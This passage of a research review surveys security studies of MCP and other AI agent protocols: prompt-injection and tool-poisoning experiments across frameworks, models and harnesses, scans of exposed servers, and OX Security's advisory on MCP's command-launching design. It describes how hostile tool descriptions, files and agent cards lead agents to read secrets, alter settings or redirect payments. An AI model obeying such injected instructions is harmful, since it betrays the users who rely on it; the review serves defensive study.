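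|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, as in MCP by default | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user to approve data passing between servers roughly halved the success rate of attacks and lowered task completion by about seven percentage points. Blocking the flow entirely reduced attack success by another 23 points but also lowered completion by a further 26 points, so it makes sense only for agents with very sensitive access. Instructing the model never to pass data between servers without confirmation was much less effective, and attacks still succeeded 47.2% of the time. The figures for user approval assume that people read each request carefully, but Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that many would get used to clicking "Allow."

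They also proposed AttestMCP, an extension to MCP. Each server would need a certificate, issued by a company such as Anthropic or Cursor, that lists what the server may do. Every message would carry a code proving which server sent it and that nobody had altered it. Hosts would label sampling requests with the server's name and ask the user before data moved from one server to another. With AttestMCP, overall attack success fell from 52.8% to 12.4%, and the median delay per message was 8.3 milliseconds.

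The effect is large, but there are several reasons not to rely on the exact figure. AttestMCP asks for the user's approval by default, yet attacks that spread between servers succeed 8.7% of the time, the same rate as when the flow is blocked entirely. If the researchers blocked it in this test, the corresponding task completion rate is 61.8%, not the 87.4% they cite for the extension. The totals are also inconsistent with the results for the four types of attack. Any weighting of the four that gives 52.8% without the extension gives at least 13.8% with it, not the reported 12.4%. Finally, Maloyan's thesis attributes the 12.4% figure to MCPSec, a larger package of defenses that also runs the agent's code in isolation. The thesis also redefines AttestMCP around a fixed table of permitted tool calls. MCPSec has not been used in production.

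The thesis is clearer than the paper about what signatures can do. If an injected instruction persuades the model to call a tool, the call comes from the legitimate client and gets a valid signature. The host limits the damage with a table of permitted calls, which it fixes before the agent reads anything untrustworthy, but an attacker can still misuse a permitted tool. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about AttestMCP and tried to get around it.

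AttestMCP is hard to compare with other defenses because authors rarely state how they count errors. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own defense for MCP, which can allow a message, block it or refer it to a person. One configuration had a false alarm rate of 11.7% when referrals of harmless messages counted as false alarms, but 1.5% when only blocked messages did. It also referred 68.5% of all messages to a person, which would be unworkable in most companies. A low error rate may therefore mean only that a defense referred the hard cases to a person.

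AttestMCP does illustrate one advantage of a dominant protocol. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), which proposes a similar extension, public MCP servers publish no proof that anyone has vetted them because there is no agreed format for it. Only the specification's maintainers can set a format that every host would check. With several tool protocols, server operators might have to obtain and publish this proof in several formats.

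### Attempts to check the result

No one appears to have repeated Maloyan and Namiot's experiment with current models and the July 2026 version of MCP. The closest earlier comparison, *Bridging AI and Software Security*, had the opposite overall result. Across 3,250 attack scenarios and seven models, attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time against direct function calls and 62.6% against MCP.

The two studies disagree less than their totals suggest. The earlier one included attacks on ordinary software, such as malformed data and attempts to overload the system, and direct function calls did worse than MCP against these. MCP did worse against attacks aimed at the model, which make up nearly all of Maloyan and Namiot's scenarios. Which approach looks safer therefore depends on the mix of attacks, and neither study based its mix on data about real attackers.

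A replication would need two conditions that differ only in the interface. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) has a tighter design for this. Its MCP tools and command-line tools come from a single definition of what the agent may do, and both pass through the same checks and code before any action is taken, so the only difference is how the tools are presented to the model.

A replication would also need more than one agent product. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP with a command line by measuring how much text models had to process, which determines most of the cost. Adding MCP multiplied the median amount by 16 in the coding agent Codex but reduced it by 43% in Claude Code. The 13 strictly matched pairs varied so much that the study calls its result inconclusive. It measured cost and not security, but an experiment on attacks could just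 as easily mistake a quirk of one product for an effect of the protocol.

### Four agent protocols on the same tasks

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared four rival protocols by running the same tasks over each with the same model, prompts and hardware. The four were A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora, a decentralized protocol. ACP had already merged into A2A when the study was first released in October 2025, so companies now have fewer real alternatives than the study covers.

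In one test, small teams of agents answered questions about documents. In another, one agent distributed 1,000 questions among four others. To test recovery from failure, the researchers shut down three of eight agents every two minutes and let them rejoin. To test security, they tried to weaken the encryption of a medical question-and-answer system, eavesdrop on it and hijack its sessions.

| Protocol | Document tasks completed (average) | Mean response time | Answer rate kept after failures | Security features present, out of five |
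|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 9.29 | 9.70 s | 98.9% | 3 |
| ACP | 5.25 | 9.66 s | 92.4% | 3 |
| ANP | 7.28 | 11.36 s | 87.0% | 5 |
| Agora | 6.27 | 13.14 s | 81.3% | 5 |

No protocol was best on every measure, mainly because there is a trade-off between speed and security. A2A and ACP send light messages over ordinary web connections, and an agent that restarts can carry on. ANP gives each agent a verifiable identity and encrypts messages from end to end, which takes extra work. Total time for the 1,000 questions ranged from 40 minutes with ACP to 55 with Agora. The difference in response time between ACP and A2A was within the margin of error.

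Before any agent failed, only about 15% of queries produced an answer under any of the protocols, and the prompts told agents to count almost any related text as an answer. The failure test therefore shows whether agents could still communicate, but is little evidence of whether their answers were right. All four protocols took about eight seconds to recover.

The security results partly reflect how the researchers set up each protocol. They hardened Agora's encryption settings themselves, and a company could add the protections that A2A lacks. None of the tests involved prompt injection or a dishonest agent. Even so, the results are a fair argument for keeping a second protocol for sensitive work. A2A was best or nearly best at everything else, so most companies would lose little by converging on it.

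Using several protocols well also requires choosing the right one each time. Du and colleagues built an automated selector and tested it on 60 descriptions of systems with one to five parts. Each part had one correct protocol. The selector chose correctly for every part in 53.5% of the systems, or 63.3% when it also had data on the protocols' past performance. For systems with five parts, these rates were only 10% and 25%. When the selector chose well, the gains were modest. For example, recovery from failures took 6.6 seconds instead of 8.

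### Many frameworks with the same omission

The experiments most directly relevant to monoculture keep the protocol fixed and vary the software. Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that connects MCP servers to a language model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 11 frameworks, plus OpenAI's interface without a framework, with 18 models and 45 scenarios. In each scenario, a malicious server tried to influence the agent, usually through a tool's description. The researchers ran the resulting 9,720 combinations in July 2026.

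Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that gave a valid result. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent took an action the attacker wanted, such as reading a secret file. In 12.1% of the successes, the secret reached the researchers' test server.

Eight of the frameworks had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, compared with 25.3% with no framework. Eight teams had written these frameworks separately, but on average the frameworks protected users no better than having none. Shaikh and Montaruli found from the code that this was because none of the frameworks checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model.

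The other three frameworks differed by accident. Attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time on Pydantic AI, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which stopped 14 of the scenarios. The rate on AG2 was only 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks depended on. On smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code, the rate was 34.4%. Accidental differences like these still help a population of agents, because an attack that works everywhere else may fail on AG2. But nobody designed them as defenses, so an update could remove them without anyone noticing.

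The choice of model mattered far more. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, and the three newest Anthropic models were all below 2%. The scenarios build on published attacks, which may have been in newer models' training data, so new attacks could succeed more often. Frameworks also had some effects that don't show in the averages. With Llama 4 Maverick, the rates for the eight similar frameworks and the bare interface differed by up to 36.5 percentage points.

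All the organizations to which Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings declined to treat them as vulnerabilities. The maintainers of MCP's SDK said that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, the most popular of the frameworks, replied that its library was not the place for validation, and Microsoft replied that its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. Each team left out the check because it expected somebody else to do it. This can cause common-mode failure even without a shared bug, since a new framework written by another team would probably leave out the check too. The maintainers of a dominant specification could settle this by stating who is responsible.

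Checking descriptions would help, but not enough. A simple scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, along with 9 of 125 honest descriptions.

Finished products vary more than the frameworks do. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven MCP clients against four attacks that used poisoned tools and found that their defenses differed significantly. The coding assistant Cline recognized one attack, refused to read the requested files and warned the user, whereas Gemini CLI and Claude Code had only partial protection. Some companies add their own checks, so diversity among products may matter more for safety than diversity among frameworks.

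### Whether three harnesses share a design flaw

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its memory and enforces its permissions. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested the harnesses OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot. Each of its 128 cases pairs an ordinary task with a malicious instruction, which the agent finds in a file, message or other material while it works. The cases cover six phases of an agent's use: configuration, adding extensions, routine operation, storing memory, taking consequential actions and recovering from an incident.

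Across 14 combinations of model and harness, attacks succeeded between 12.6% and 80.9% of the time. Four models ran on all three harnesses, and attacks on them succeeded an average of 33% of the time on Nanobot, 42% on Hermes and 55% on OpenClaw. One of them, GLM-5.2, had the lowest rate of all on Nanobot but 54.7% on OpenClaw. Changing the software around a model could therefore make it much safer or more dangerous. Attacks sometimes succeeded even when the model flagged a risk. On OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 flagged a risk in 97.9% of runs, but attacks still succeeded in 31.2%.

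Configuration was the weakest phase on all three harnesses, but this does not show that their developers copied the same flawed design. If the harnesses were independent and each was equally likely to be weakest in any of the six phases, all three would have the same weakest phase only one time in 36. But they were not independent in this experiment, because they ran the same cases with the same four models. If the 22 configuration cases are harder than the others, any harness would probably do worst on them.

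The researchers' reading of the agents' work supports this alternative. In a typical configuration case, the user asks the agent to set up a searchable index, and the settings file supplied with the task specifies that a secret be stored in plain text. The user has authorized the agent to change settings, and the attack alters just one of them, so the harmful change looks like part of the job.

Difficulty of this kind doesn't explain everything, and the harnesses' designs apparently matter in some phases. The cases about consequential actions work in much the same way, for example by changing the recipient of a payment the user has authorized. OpenClaw was also weak in that phase, but Nanobot had more trouble with stored memory.

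*HarnessSafe* (2026), a similar study with 328 cases and seven harnesses, included matched controls to check whether the ordinary tasks alone led to violations. The results suggest that they didn't, so the agents probably would not have made the same mistakes without an attacker. But the controls don't show whether some attacks are harder to notice than others. Researchers could test this by running the configuration cases on two versions of one harness, only one of which requires separate approval for sensitive settings. Bai and colleagues say they did not isolate causes in this way.

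For now, task difficulty is the better explanation, and HarnessRisk is weak evidence of a shared design flaw. Shaikh and Montaruli have stronger evidence because they looked at the code and found that the check was missing. Developers can fix a design flaw, but switching harnesses may not help much if the task is hard for every model.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do, using 27 programmers at two universities. Without communicating with each other, the programmers each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 tests, the programs ran on a million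 random inputs. Multiple programs failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometric calculations. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that they may also misread an ambiguous specification in the same way or choose similar designs.

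Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Many of the joint failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

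Diversity still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. About two thirds of all possible groups of three had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure per million inputs.

Separately written MCP software would probably also share some flaws, especially where the specification is hard to follow or open to interpretation. Separately designed protocols probably share flaws too, so the worked example is more realistic when it includes a common cause. Clearer rules could make different implementations fail together less often, but they would not remove flaws in the specification itself, such as those A2ABreak found.

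Two other differences make the experiments an imperfect guide. Each product normally relies on one implementation to read MCP messages, so a correct SDK can't outvote a faulty one. Knight and Leveson also used random inputs, on which joint failures were rare, whereas an attacker would search for inputs that make many programs fail. A small overlap between the faults of different implementations could therefore do more harm than its frequency suggests.

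These results weaken the case for diverse implementations but don't refute it. The coding agents' programs still failed on different inputs much of the time, and voting reduced failures even though they were correlated. Companies can reasonably expect a second implementation to protect against some bugs, as other TLS libraries did with Heartbleed, but multiplying the two failure rates together would underestimate the risk that both fail.

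### The number of protocols

None of these experiments varied the number of protocols in a population of agents. Maloyan and Namiot compared MCP with direct function calls, which are not a rival standard. Du and colleagues changed the protocol but normally had every agent in a system use the same one. Their selector could mix protocols within a system, but they measured performance and security features, not how far an attack would spread. Shaikh and Montaruli used only MCP, and Bai and colleagues varied models and harnesses. Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from one specification.

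A direct test would divide a few hundred simulated agents among one, two or four protocols, plant a flaw in one protocol, and count how many agents an attacker could compromise. Researchers would have to repeat the test with agents that trust messages from other groups, with agents that support every protocol, and with different models, because theory suggests each condition could change the result. The test seems feasible with existing tools. Until someone runs it, estimates of how the number of protocols affects safety will depend on theoretical models and comparisons with older software.

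## Measurements of deployed servers

Scans of public MCP servers suggest that many operators skip even basic authentication. Most servers also appear to use older versions of the protocol, so new safety rules take longer to have an effect. It is much harder to tell from these scans whether several protocols would do better, because nobody has measured the alternatives in the same way.

### Authentication on 7,973 remote servers

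*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) searched for servers using FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index devices and services on the internet rather than web pages. The study started from 28,715 candidate addresses. The researchers sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these at random, and all but one were MCP servers.

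Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without any authentication. Another 2,312 relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth. Authorization is optional in MCP, so an open server does not necessarily violate the specification, and some have nothing to protect. Most of the open servers that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake. Anyone who found it could look up more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

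The researchers then looked for mistakes in servers that did use OAuth. They needed to complete a sign-in on each one, so they chose the 1,118 that advertised Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an unknown program register itself. After they removed duplicates and servers they could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, 119 remained. All 119 had at least one flaw, and together they had 325. The researchers reported the serious flaws and obtained nine CVE identifiers, the public numbers that security teams use to track vulnerabilities.

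These 119 servers are about 5% of those with OAuth, and they are not a random sample. Servers behind company access controls may be better protected. To be selected, a server also had to let programs register, and this feature proved the weakest. Of the 119 servers, 114 let an anonymous program register any return address. An attacker who registered their own address and persuaded a user to approve a sign-in could receive the code that gives access to the user's account.

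Open registration accepts unknown clients by design, so this result may reflect MCP's advice as much as developers' carelessness. The specification recommended open registration for months before deprecating it, and seven of the nine CVE identifiers involve it.

Another 2025 rule requires clients to use Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), which confirms that the program redeeming a sign-in code is the one that requested it. But 81 of the 119 servers accepted sign-ins without this protection or with a weakened form of it. An attacker can use a client that ignores the rule, so the server has to refuse such requests. On 72 servers, the approval page also did not show where the sign-in code would go, so users could not judge what they were approving.

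### The 414 servers in *Exposed by Design*

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) gathered candidate servers from eleven sources, including certificate logs, code-sharing sites, software package directories, MCP directories and device search engines. Four scans between July 15 and July 24, 2026, confirmed 640 different servers, and Padilla ran security tests on 414 of them.

Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. The paper also reports an authentication weakness in 380 servers, but this is the same finding. A server protected by a strong API key would still be counted as having the weakness if it did not use OAuth.

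The 68 reportable vulnerabilities are better evidence of danger, because Padilla checked them by hand and filed a security advisory for each. One exposed a collection of documents to unauthorized searches. Another let a caller use a server to reach a cloud provider's internal service, which can hold credentials. A third let a user's input replace a model's instructions. Nineteen advisories were public when the paper appeared, and Padilla was withholding the other 49 to give maintainers time to respond.

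Padilla's other counts are less certain. For example, the figure of 38 servers with command injection comes from automated tests whose error rate Padilla has not yet measured. Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to let callers without a credential run commands on the server's computer, but identified them largely from their names and descriptions.

### Why the rates differ

The headline figures of 40.55% and 91.8% measure different things. Comparing the studies on the same measures changes the picture.

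| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Servers without OAuth | 69.5% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| Servers that required no credential at all | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

The servers in Padilla's data look worse on OAuth but better on open access. The second row is based on all 464 servers from the July 21 scan, the only scan for which Padilla reported this count.

The OAuth figure is high partly because Padilla left out servers that required credentials at the opening message, which are the most likely to use OAuth. This makes 91.8% a poor estimate for MCP servers in general. Padilla counted a server as open access only if a caller could use a tool directly without a credential. Some servers answer the opening message without a credential but require one later. That difference may also explain why the paper describes all the tested servers as having no authentication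 requirement, which otherwise conflicts with the 22.8%.

The researchers also looked in different places. Device search engines find servers that nobody meant to advertise, such as forgotten test servers, but miss many that are behind firewalls and content delivery networks. Directories list servers that someone wants others to use.

Whether a server requires authentication also varies greatly with where it is hosted. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) covers 56 servers hosted by Smithery, a commercial platform with its own directory, and 20 hosted elsewhere. Smithery places one sign-in gateway in front of all its servers. Of its 56 servers, 53 required authentication and the other three failed to connect. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, ten required authentication and seven were open. The sample is small, and operators who choose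 Smithery may be more careful anyway, but a survey's results clearly depend on how many Smithery-hosted servers it includes.

The studies' dates also differ. One of the CVE identifiers that Zhou and colleagues obtained for an open server dates from 2025, so some of their data may be many months older than Padilla's. Neither study can show the effect of the MCP version released on July 28, 2026. An average of the two rates would not describe any real group of servers.

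### Uptake of the July 2026 version

Cloud providers, SDK maintainers and tool companies announced support for the July release within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. Most server operators have been slower. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,000 remote servers from the official registry. On October 24 and again on November 24, they sent each server one request in the new format and one in the old. Among servers whose answers revealed a version, 79.7% answered only the old-format request in October and 72.9% in November.

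The drop of almost seven percentage points overstates the change, because the number of servers that revealed a version fell from 626 to 549, and part of that fall followed a failure at one host. Tracking the same servers over both months is more informative. Of the 422 servers that answered only the old format in October and still revealed a version in November, 27 (6.4%) had begun to answer the new one.

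Sixteen of these 27 servers were under one domain. Those 16 and one other had responded to the new request in October by asking for credentials, so they may already have supported it. Among servers that did not respond this way in October, only 10 of 386 (2.6%) moved in a month. At rates between 2.6% and 6.4% a month, half of the remaining servers would take about ten months to a little over two years to move. One month is little data for a forecast, but an August preprint by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, which Wang and colleagues cite, also found little early adoption, with 3 of 188 servers supporting the new version about four weeks after its release.

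Many servers are more than one version behind. In November, 523 servers still accepted the old opening message, and 120 of them (23%) answered with a version from before June 2025. Those versions do not require a server to reject tokens meant for another server.

The number of people this puts at risk is hard to estimate. The 523 servers all answered without credentials, so many may not use tokens at all. Another 275 servers required authentication and returned no version, although the authorization rules matter most for them. The July protection against mix-up attacks depends mainly on clients, which Wang and colleagues did not test. Operators might also install a small security fix faster than the July version, which was a major redesign.

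Slow uptake of the July version limits central control, because gateways can't use its tool-name header with older servers and have to inspect the messages instead.

Clients have lagged behind specification changes too. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that in August 2025 only 95 of 341 clients supported the recommended way of connecting to remote servers, so an operator who drops the old method too early loses users.

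### Patches and shared code

Developers often take weeks to correct a mistake in a single server. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studied publicly reported flaws that let untrusted input reach a dangerous operation. Maintainers fixed some of these flaws, taking 37.3 days on average. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Maintainers gave high priority to 62% of the reports and ignored 6%. None of these studies measured how long operators then take to install a fix.

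A correction in an official SDK could reach far more products at once. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 13 places where the Python SDK did not enforce MCP's rules and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. The same versions had passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official test suite, so the maintainers' promise to test every new rule will help only to the extent that the tests catch such omissions. Two of the omissions, both involving malformed web addresses, appeared in both SDKs, and all 32 public servers that completed the researchers' test accepted those addresses.

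Accepting a malformed address is probably harmless in many products, but it is a clear example of one omission appearing across a whole sample. This result does not prove that the SDKs caused the omission. Sun and colleagues criticize other testing tools because probing a server from outside cannot show whether a fault lies in the SDK or in the server's own code.

A fix to an SDK also only reaches developers who use that SDK. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source host applications and found that 18.9% had their own client code instead of an official SDK.

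In the same survey, 90.8% of the applications had some form of logging, but only 37.2% required a person's approval before a tool could run. MCP marks both logging and the ability to refuse a tool call as SHOULD, so the wording does not explain the difference. It may arise because logs help developers find their own errors, while approval prompts interrupt users. Majeed and colleagues used a language model to classify the applications and counted each one once, however many people used it, so a change in one of the largest hosts could affect more people than these percentages suggest.

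### Optional rules and unmaintained servers

Some operators may be active but have no pressing reason to change, since authorization is optional and old versions have no end date. According to Padilla, a common way of creating a server leaves out authentication, so the operator has to do extra work to make it safe.

The registry contains evidence of this. Of the 991 servers in Wang and colleagues' sample with a retrievable history, 581 first appeared in the registry after Sunkavalli's August scan. All but 501 of the full sample of 1,000 were classified as old-format-only in October, so at least 80 of the 581 newly listed servers were in that group. Somebody listed these servers at least four weeks after the new version came out. Some may be older programs that were new only to the registry, but complete neglect is unlikely to explain all of them.

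A central fix can work for active operators. The maintainers could make a safe setting the default in the SDKs or turn a recommendation into a requirement, and large hosts could refuse servers that don't comply. Smithery's gateway already works this way, which supports the case for a dominant protocol, but it also has drawbacks. Authentication stopped Sohail from inspecting the tool descriptions of 63 of the 76 servers he reached, and a fault in the gateway could affect every server behind it.

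Other servers have nobody to install a fix. Padilla found some servers still running after their maintainers had abandoned the code. It is unclear how many servers are abandoned. Guo and colleagues reported that developers had updated 40.9% of servers in the previous 90 days and left 21.9% inactive for more than a year. The second figure can't describe abandoned MCP servers, because the researchers finished collecting data in September 2025, less than ten months after MCP's release.

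Many servers disappear. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. The servers Padilla rated most dangerous were less likely to disappear, with 9 of 41 (22.0%) gone. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote servers still working fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks. A server that has shut down can't be attacked, but its operator may start the same flawed program again at another address.

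Changing SHOULD to MUST in a protocol's specification does not fix an unmaintained server that keeps running. A registry can remove the server, a hosting platform can shut it down, or a host can refuse to connect to it. Each of these measures protects users by taking a tool away from them, much as Chrome does when it blocks an insecure website.

One fix can therefore be available to everyone without protecting everyone, because active operators may need a reason to install it and abandoned servers need somebody else to act. The existing measurements do not show which group is larger, since Wang and colleagues recorded how servers responded but not why. Researchers could begin to separate the two groups by checking whether servers stuck on an old version have had any code updates since July 28. Frequent updates would suggest that active operators have not upgraded because the rules are optional,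 while no updates would suggest abandonment.

### The missing comparison group

High flaw rates in MCP servers do not show that fragmentation would be safer. Researchers would also need comparable rates for other protocols or private connectors.

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million web domains for A2A agent cards and found 310 valid ones. Two reviewers classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction to make its agent the top recommendation for cryptocurrency analysis.

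The reviewers judged only the text of the cards. The study does not report how many agents required authentication, which is also optional in A2A, or how many had software flaws. Its count may be low, because the researchers required every mandatory field of A2A version 1.0 and could have missed cards in an older format. The count would also omit cards that companies share only through private catalogs.

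Private connectors are even harder to study because they have no common opening message and many operate only inside companies, so a researcher can't find them with one internet-wide search. Researchers could count 7,973 MCP servers because the protocol is uniform, but that uniformity also helps attackers find them. Private connectors could have just as many flaws that nobody has counted.

A 2022 study of ordinary web services by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. That makes it less remarkable that all 119 MCP servers had at least one flaw. MCP looks worse on PKCE, which testers could bypass or weaken on 68% of the MCP servers, compared with 43% of the OAuth providers that supported it. But the tests and samples differed, so the gap may not be due to MCP.

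According to earlier research summarized in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the maintenance problems found in a set of 1,899 open-source MCP servers were comparable to those of other open-source software. Many weaknesses in MCP servers may therefore be ordinary software problems that would also occur under a different protocol.

*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* also describes research on 116 official MCP servers, 89% of which relied at least partly on a pre-existing web API. Researchers could make a closer comparison by testing the MCP server and the API for the same service to see whether the server omits checks that the API enforces. This would show whether MCP adds risk to a company's existing systems. To measure the effect of fragmentation, they would also need a second widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, and MCP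 currently has no rival of comparable size.

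## Case reports of a shared design flaw and of poisoned registries

In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that a weakness in how MCP starts servers on a user's own computer had spread through products from different developers. Anthropic declined to change the design. Internet scans can show how many servers are open to attack, but not how a weakness spreads between products in this way. Other reports from 2025 and 2026 describe malicious or compromised packages that reached users through registries, code-sharing sites and, in some cases, package names that models reproduced from their training data.

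### How MCP starts a local server

A host reaches a remote MCP server over the web, but it has to start a local server itself. A configuration setting specifies which program to run and with what options. The host runs this command, then exchanges messages with the program through standard input and output (STDIO), the basic channels programs use to pass text to each other. The official SDKs include code for all of this.

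That code runs whatever command it finds in the setting. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the host gets an error, but only after the command has run. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* describes how OX's researchers noticed this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that lets users add their own MCP servers. They first suspected a component from LangChain, then traced the behavior to Anthropic's original MCP code.

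People who set up a server on their own laptop could run the same command without MCP, so the design doesn't let them do anything new. The design becomes dangerous when an outsider can influence the setting that specifies the command. If a company's website lets visitors add MCP servers, a visitor may be able to run commands on the company's computer and read its databases, stored credentials and chat histories.

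OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways products let this happen. Some, including GPT Researcher, accepted a command from anyone who could reach their settings page. Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, allowed only certain commands, but their filters were incomplete. In the code editor Windsurf, a web page that the agent read could change the configuration without the user's approval. DocsGPT and Letta offered only remote servers in their menus, but the software behind the menus still accepted requests to start local ones.

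### OX's counts and estimates

The headline figures come from OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. They are of very different kinds.

| Figure | Basis | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 150 million downloads | Sum of download counts | Includes repeated and overlapping downloads |
| More than 7,000 public servers | Count from an internet scan | Finding a server does not show that outsiders can change its settings |
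| Up to 200,000 vulnerable instances | Estimate | Most of these are servers that the scan did not find |
| Six live commercial platforms | Count of OX's own successful tests | The platforms were not a random sample |
| At least ten CVE identifiers | Count of published vulnerabilities | Leaves out products whose developers rejected the finding |

*Ox Security Report*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, suggests that the 150 million figure combines downloads of Anthropic's Python SDK (73 million), LiteLLM (57 million) and FastMCP (22 million), which total 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP belong to other developers and depend on the SDK, so one installation can count twice. In a later article, an OX researcher nevertheless writes that Anthropic's own source code has been downloaded more than 150 million times.

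The 200,000 figure has shifted too. It is an upper limit in the April announcement but a minimum in OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, which lists "200K+ exposed servers." According to flyingpenguin, the scan found 7,374 servers, so even the upper limit is an estimate about 27 times the number found.

The CVE identifiers are firmer evidence. The August 2026 version of OX Security's advisory lists 12 identifiers for 12 products, correcting an April table that gave Bisheng and Jaaz the same one. It also lists five identifiers that other researchers had obtained for the same weakness in single products, including the code editor Cursor and MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers. Because different people found the same problem separately, it is unlikely to be a coincidence or an invention of OX's marketing.

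OX sells security software and added detection of this weakness to its products after the research, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, says the report is worth reading but its headline is broader than the technical finding. OX ran its commands on the six platforms as tests, and its reports don't identify anyone who lost data to a criminal using the weakness.

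OX names the official Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs. The flyingpenguin post extends the finding to all ten languages with an official SDK. Rewriting the code in another language gave no protection because each SDK reproduced the same design. Heartbleed, by contrast, did not affect websites that used other TLS libraries.

### Who should check the command

In a reply quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic told OX that running a command is an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." In a second reply, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said the finding isn't a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. On this view, developers must check any command they accept from somebody else.

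The second reply fits coding assistants fairly well, since most of them ask before changing the file, but OX found that their users could approve a change without knowing what was in it. The reply does not fit a public website, where the person adding the server may be the attacker and nobody else is asked to approve anything.

Other companies gave similar answers. LangChain said that application authors must validate untrusted input. FastMCP's maintainers pointed to the MCP specification, and Cursor's developers said the behavior was by design. Framework developers had responded similarly to Shaikh and Montaruli's findings about poisoned tool descriptions. In both cases, the developers of each layer left the check to those of another.

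OX answered that "Developers are not security engineers," and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to find and fix a weakness in an SDK they trusted. In *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, SecurityWeek accepts that developers are responsible for what they build, but sees OX's many successful tests as proof that they often fail in that responsibility. OX argued that one change to the official SDKs would have instantly protected every product that depends on them.

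OX made four proposals:

- Run only commands that a server declares in a published manifest.
- Block risky programs by default.
- Require developers to turn on a clearly labeled "dangerous mode" before their product accepts commands from elsewhere.
- Have marketplaces verify the developers of the servers they list.

Anthropic declined all four, according to flyingpenguin. The blog's author promotes his own security gateway for agents, so he too has an interest in the dispute.

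The second proposal is weaker than it looks. Flowise had already limited which programs could run, and OX got around the limit in a single step by using a permitted program to run something else. This weakens Anthropic's position, since Flowise's developers checked their input and still failed to block the attack. It also weakens OX's position, because a simple list of permitted programs in the SDKs would probably have had the same gap in every product at once.

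An opt-in "dangerous mode" seems more promising. DocsGPT and Letta apparently never meant to let users start local servers, so an SDK that refused to do so by default would probably have protected them. It would have helped less with products designed to let users add any server, because their developers would have turned the mode on. The manifest would limit what an outsider could run through a legitimate server's entry, but someone would still have to decide whose manifests to trust.

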